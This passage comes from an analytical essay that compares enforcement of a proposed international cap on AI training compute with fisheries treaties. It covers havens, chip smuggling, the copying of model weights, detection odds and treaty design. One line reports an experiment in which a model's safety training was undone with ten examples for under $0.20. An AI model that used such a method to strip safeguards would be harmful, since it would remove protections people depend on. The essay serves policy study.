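Finke proposes such a clause for extraordinary events, with four months' notice. In his example, an outsider has bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest large site so far took about four months to build, so a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead. That reasoning depends on a high limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, an outsider that rented 1,000 existing chips could complete four training runs of that size during the notice period. Finke acknowledges that smaller sites may be quicker to build, and that reliable monitoring of chips would give the signatories more warning.

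A fishing vessel outside the treaty takes part of the members' catch, but in Finke's scenario one outsider could lead the members to abandon their limits altogether. A potential haven therefore has much more bargaining power than its share of world computing would suggest, and the members have good reason to spend heavily on bringing it into the treaty early.

### Closing the door behind them

Governments outside the leading group may see a cap as a way for rich countries to keep their advantage. The United States and China have already trained models far above 10^24 FLOP. If they then prohibit such training, everyone else has to buy or borrow those two countries' models. Fishing states know this complaint well, because regional bodies have often divided quotas by past catch, which rewards the fleets that depleted the stock most.

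Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, explain why such a complaint could matter. They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could host the training of dangerous models, and that developing countries have shaped earlier treaties through the arguments they adopted. These included the argument in climate talks that cutting emissions would hold back growth, and the argument that public health should come before patents. Abungu and colleagues ask what would follow if these governments came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development, in which case a cap would look like a barrier to escaping poverty.

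Supporters of a cap can reply that the leaders would give up the most. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement, which would stop American and Chinese companies from training larger models too. This is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. India has always refused to join that treaty for this reason. A catastrophe would also harm countries that had no part in causing it. But the leaders would keep the models they had already trained and most of the chips that run them, so the reply does not fully answer the complaint.

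The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. A compute cap could not safely do this, because a single training run during the grace period might produce the model that the treaty exists to prevent. The treaty would instead have to compensate poorer members with money, services and a say in decisions. Trager and colleagues would put states without leading AI industries on their organisation's board. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council and would decide whether to admit others. A government that gave up its right to train large models would have to trust those two not to withdraw its access to AI in a later dispute, so it would have a strong case for demanding that the treaty guarantee access.

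## Where fishing and AI training differ

A forbidden training run differs from a forbidden fishing voyage in at least nine ways. Three help governments stop the run, five help the company, and one, the ability to direct the work from another country, helps both.

| Difference | Effect on evasion | Measures it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres are fixed and visible | Harder | Inspections, the host state's due diligence |
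| Few companies can train frontier models | Harder | Rules on owners, blacklists |
| Advanced chips come from few suppliers | Harder | Refusal of chips and service |
| Anyone with the files can copy a trained model | Easier | Market bans, seizures, fines |
| A model can be valuable without being sold | Easier | Market bans |
| Engineers can direct the work from another country | Both | Rules on nationals, the host state's due diligence |
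| One successful run may be enough | Easier | All, especially those that act afterwards |
| New models appear within months | Easier | Blacklists, changes to the treaty |
| The state outside the treaty may be a great power | Easier | All, especially trade measures and chip refusal |

### Fixed sites, few companies and few chip makers

A fishing vessel can switch off its tracking signal and reappear months later in another ocean, but a data centre stays in one place. The largest ones also draw as much power as a city, so they are hard to hide from satellites and grid operators. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents as detectable. That number is based on a single analysis, and the paper acknowledges large uncertainty about what an owner could conceal by trying.

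A 10^24 FLOP run that takes a month needs only a tenth as many chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Visibility therefore helps a lot in detecting the largest runs but only a little near a 10^24 cap. This advantage shrinks every year as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

A data centre in a non-party state also has a protection that ships lack, because it never leaves its host's territory. Poaching vessels eventually have to enter some state's port.

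The small number of companies is a more dependable advantage. Belfield expects that governments could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, whereas more than 1,200 fishing vessels flew a foreign flag in 2018, many of them owned through shell companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research. A government could find out where most of them work, which makes rules on owners and nationals much easier to apply. But a leading AI company has more influence over its government than a Galician fishing family had over Spain's.

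Chips give regulators of AI training their biggest advantage over regulators of fishing. Any competent shipyard can build a trawler. By Belfield's count, many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status would make it hard to admit as a party to an international agreement. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in its own right, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the inspecting agency.

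Chips are still smuggled even though their supply is concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the 2025 price of an H100, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about six days. A 10^26 FLOP run would take the same chips about a year and a half, so smuggling on this scale would barely help a company that wanted to train a model of that size.

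### After the run is finished

A patrol that seizes a hold full of toothfish takes away the poacher's profit. Seizing a server achieves much less, because, as Trager and colleagues note, people can copy a model's files exactly. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so many more people can use a forbidden model than could have made it.

They can also change it cheaply. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than $0.20. He argues that restrictions in any one country are unlikely to contain models whose weights are already public, because the weights can be copied. Scher and colleagues' draft would set a separate, lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, to limit what people can do with them. Inspectors would have even more trouble finding those runs, because they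 need a tenth of the computation.

Because a trained model can be copied, every remedy that takes effect after training is weaker. A fine can still take money from the developer, and a market ban can still reduce its sales unless the developer uses the model only in-house, but neither removes the model. Governments would have to rely mainly on steps they can take before training ends, such as withholding chips or cutting off a cloud customer partway through a run. A late response is more useful in fishing, because a vessel that loses its market this year won't take next year's fish.

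A fishing crew has to be aboard, but engineers can run a cluster in Brazil from an office in Paris. Staff and their families can stay where they want to live, and the host state sees only a tenant renting machines. One effect of remote work is therefore to make a haven easier to use than if everyone had to move there.

It also leaves the engineers within reach of the police. An engineer who directs a forbidden run from Paris is acting in France, so France could make that an offence under ordinary territorial law, without the obstacle that defeated Spain's criminal case over toothfish. Richardson and colleagues note that a state may also claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has substantial effects in its territory. Prosecutors would still need evidence of what the engineers were doing over an encrypted connection, and a determined company could fly a small team to the haven. A ban on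 directing such runs would therefore be most useful against companies that want to keep most of their staff at home.

### When one success is enough

The harm from overfishing adds up across vessels. Suppose ten vessels each try to take 1,000 tonnes beyond a treaty's limit, and officials stop each one with 90 percent probability. On average, one vessel gets through and takes 1,000 of the 10,000 tonnes, so the stock loses about a tenth of its protection. Most fisheries officials would regard that result as a major success.

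Now suppose that ten companies each attempt a forbidden training run, with the same 90 percent chance of being stopped. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65, or 65 percent.

If a single success defeats the cap's purpose, the cap will probably fail. The chance of at least one success rises to 90 percent over 22 attempts, and Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary.

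| Chance of stopping each attempt | Average share of illegal catch that gets through | Chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", so their draft agreement goes further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed members agree not to help others get nuclear weapons. Parties to the AI agreement would also have to assist other members' reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence anywhere, or at least not impede them.

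The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If all ten companies depended on one smuggling route, and officials had a 90 percent chance of closing it, the chance of any success would be only 10 percent, but if one company succeeded, all ten would. Companies may also learn from one another's failures, but officials learn too, so it is hard to predict whether later attempts would be more or less likely to work.

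A more important question is whether one successful violation is enough to cause a catastrophe. A run slightly above 10^24 FLOP today would probably produce a model weaker than many already in use. Scher and colleagues set their cap low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so some violations would be harmless. If only one successful run in ten produced a catastrophic model, the chance of catastrophe over ten attempts would fall from 65 percent to 9.6 percent. That is still alarming, but a coalition would have a chance to discover a violation and respond. Even a harmless violation could end the treaty if members concluded that a rival was overtaking them.

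Low detection rates can deter cheating without preventing it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival countries that each decide whether to break an AI agreement in secret. The chance of catching a cheat in time is

1 − e^(−mw),

where m is the rate at which monitors find violations and w is the time they have before it is too late. With the payoffs in the paper's example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating no more attractive than complying. At that level, monitors take about 31 months on average to find a violation, which implies that w is about a year. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent with the same w, monitors would have to find violations in about five months on average, and the paper warns that countries may refuse to join if monitoring costs too much.

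Fisheries enforcement can succeed without stopping every offender. A heavy fine can make poaching unprofitable even if officials catch only one offender in eight, and the few vessel owners who keep poaching do limited damage. A compute cap meant to prevent catastrophe must also stop developers whom punishment does not deter, including any that expect to build a model powerful enough to protect them from it.

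### If harm from AI builds up gradually

Some people expect most harm from AI to accumulate through fraud, lost jobs, surveillance and accidents. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. These harms add up, though much of the rise may come from wider use of AI and more attention to its failures.

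If they are the main danger, a cap that stops nine runs in ten could be well worth having. Governments could also learn from the failures. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems once they are in use, points out that aviation regulators accept some accidents and invest heavily in learning from each one. That approach makes no sense when nobody would recover from the accident.

Even gradual harm from AI would not fall exactly in proportion to the number of forbidden training runs stopped. A fishing vessel that evades enforcement can sell only the fish it caught, but a single forbidden model can supply as many users as ten could, because copies cost almost nothing. Stopping nine runs in ten might therefore prevent much less than nine-tenths of the harm. Gradual harm helps governments mainly by giving them time to notice and respond.

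Fishing has tipping points too. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed, and more than thirty years later the stock had still not fully recovered. A treaty that let through a tenth of the illegal catch might not save a stock already close to collapse.

### Months against decades

Fisheries enforcement developed slowly. The port agreement took effect fifteen years after FAO defined IUU fishing, and China joined nine years after that. Even the tuna bans, among the quicker measures, took about two years from a plan to the first agreed ban. Toothfish survived the delay because enough of them remained when the illegal catch fell.

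AI developers work on a different timescale from fishing fleets. Finke puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the fastest-built large data centre took four months. Belfield, who favours institutions modelled on nuclear ones, acknowledges that the nuclear regime took decades to develop.

One government acting alone can also be slow. The United States restricted chip purchases by Chinese-owned companies abroad, but took three years to extend those restrictions to chip rentals. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 27 over those three years. A treaty body would also need its members to agree before it could close such a gap.

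Negotiators can design a treaty to allow some quick action. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the training cap or the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. But either the United States or China could veto the change, so this power would be least useful when one of them was the source of the risk. Trager and colleagues recommend that governments agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit, and leave enforcement to national regulators, who can act quickly.

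A treaty could have some control over the pace of AI. Seven-month gaps and four-month construction projects come from an industry that is free to spend as much as it can raise. If a cap and limits on research slowed the leading developers, a company outside the treaty would have fewer new methods to copy, and officials might have years to respond instead of months. This would only work if the treaty slowed nearly all the leaders, which again depends on who joins.

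### If the United States or China stays outside

Belize, Honduras and Cambodia had small economies and earned little from fishing vessels. Importing countries lost almost nothing by refusing their fish, and those governments had few ways to retaliate. An AI coalition that faced the United States or China would have much more to lose and could face serious retaliation.

Gomes, using data from the research group Epoch AI, puts roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China. The American share is higher than the 54 percent that Richardson and colleagues used, but by either measure a coalition without the United States would be capping the smaller part of the industry. It would also lose its strongest leverage, control over the chip supply. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the other governments with some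 control over the supply all rely on the United States for their security, so they would be very reluctant to refuse it chips or equipment.

A coalition with the United States but without China could still withhold advanced chips from China, as the United States already does. China could respond by making more of its own chips, selling them to other non-parties, and restricting exports that coalition members need. Market bans would hurt Chinese developers abroad, but the developers would still have a home market of more than a billion people.

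Great powers sometimes change course under pressure. The United States rewrote its shrimp rules after losing at the World Trade Organization, and China joined the port agreement perhaps partly because its vessels already faced inspections under it. Neither government had to give up anything it considered vital to its security. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the UN Security Council share many interests in aviation and atomic power, including keeping nuclear weapons from other states, but that their interests in AI diverge more.

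Nuclear history is more instructive here than fishing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They also argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further proliferation. In another, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening each other's AI infrastructure, and no fisheries body has ever had to consider anything similar.

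Finke doubts that the treaty would tightly bind even the great powers that joined it. Unless members could halt one another's computing, he expects those powers to comply mostly to protect their reputations. Port refusals and market bans can discipline Sierra Leone, but an AI treaty would need the willing support of the United States and China.

### Trade models or arms-control models

Trager and colleagues make the fullest case for borrowing from trade and transport. They model their certification scheme on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering rules. They argue that civilian regulation is the natural place to start because private companies do most frontier AI development, and they describe arms control as often unsuccessful, difficult and slow. They also prefer national regulators to international inspectors, who might leak a company's secrets.

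*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) supports part of this case by arguing that governments are unwilling to create anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact did not even mention an agency for AI. Many of the works Hatz reviews raise further objections to an "IAEA for AI": software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and governments do not agree about the danger as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

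Those who prefer arms-control models point to the severity of the harm and the physical nature of computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for enforceable commitments backed by technical inspections. Belfield finds the nuclear analogy appealing because frontier training needs scarce, expensive and visible equipment. Scher and colleagues also cite arms treaties that set numerical limits, such as the 1974 agreement that capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons, but they caution that such precedents show an arrangement is feasible, not that it will work. In a study described by Hatz, Baker answers the complaint about software by arguing that verification might be no harder than in past nuclear agreements if inspectors concentrate on chips.

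Several authors take something from both camps. Gomes wants a body that does for AI roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear technology, but he also warns that restrictions without supervised alternatives push users towards offshore providers. *Beyond Training* takes incident reporting from aviation and methods for checking compliance between countries from arms control. The World Internet Conference draws on the IAEA's inspections and the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement. It also criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking, a criticism that applies to both camps because Trager and colleagues, Belfield, and Scher and colleagues all propose withholding chips from outsiders. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University helped lead the World Internet Conference's project and is also one of Trager's co-authors, so the two camps are not entirely separate.

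Much of the disagreement is about how many failures a treaty can have and still work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal. A fisheries body with only four states fishing outside its rules would be among the most successful in the world. But if one forbidden training run could be catastrophic, an AI treaty would have to do better than the NPT, the arms-control agreement its supporters most often cite.
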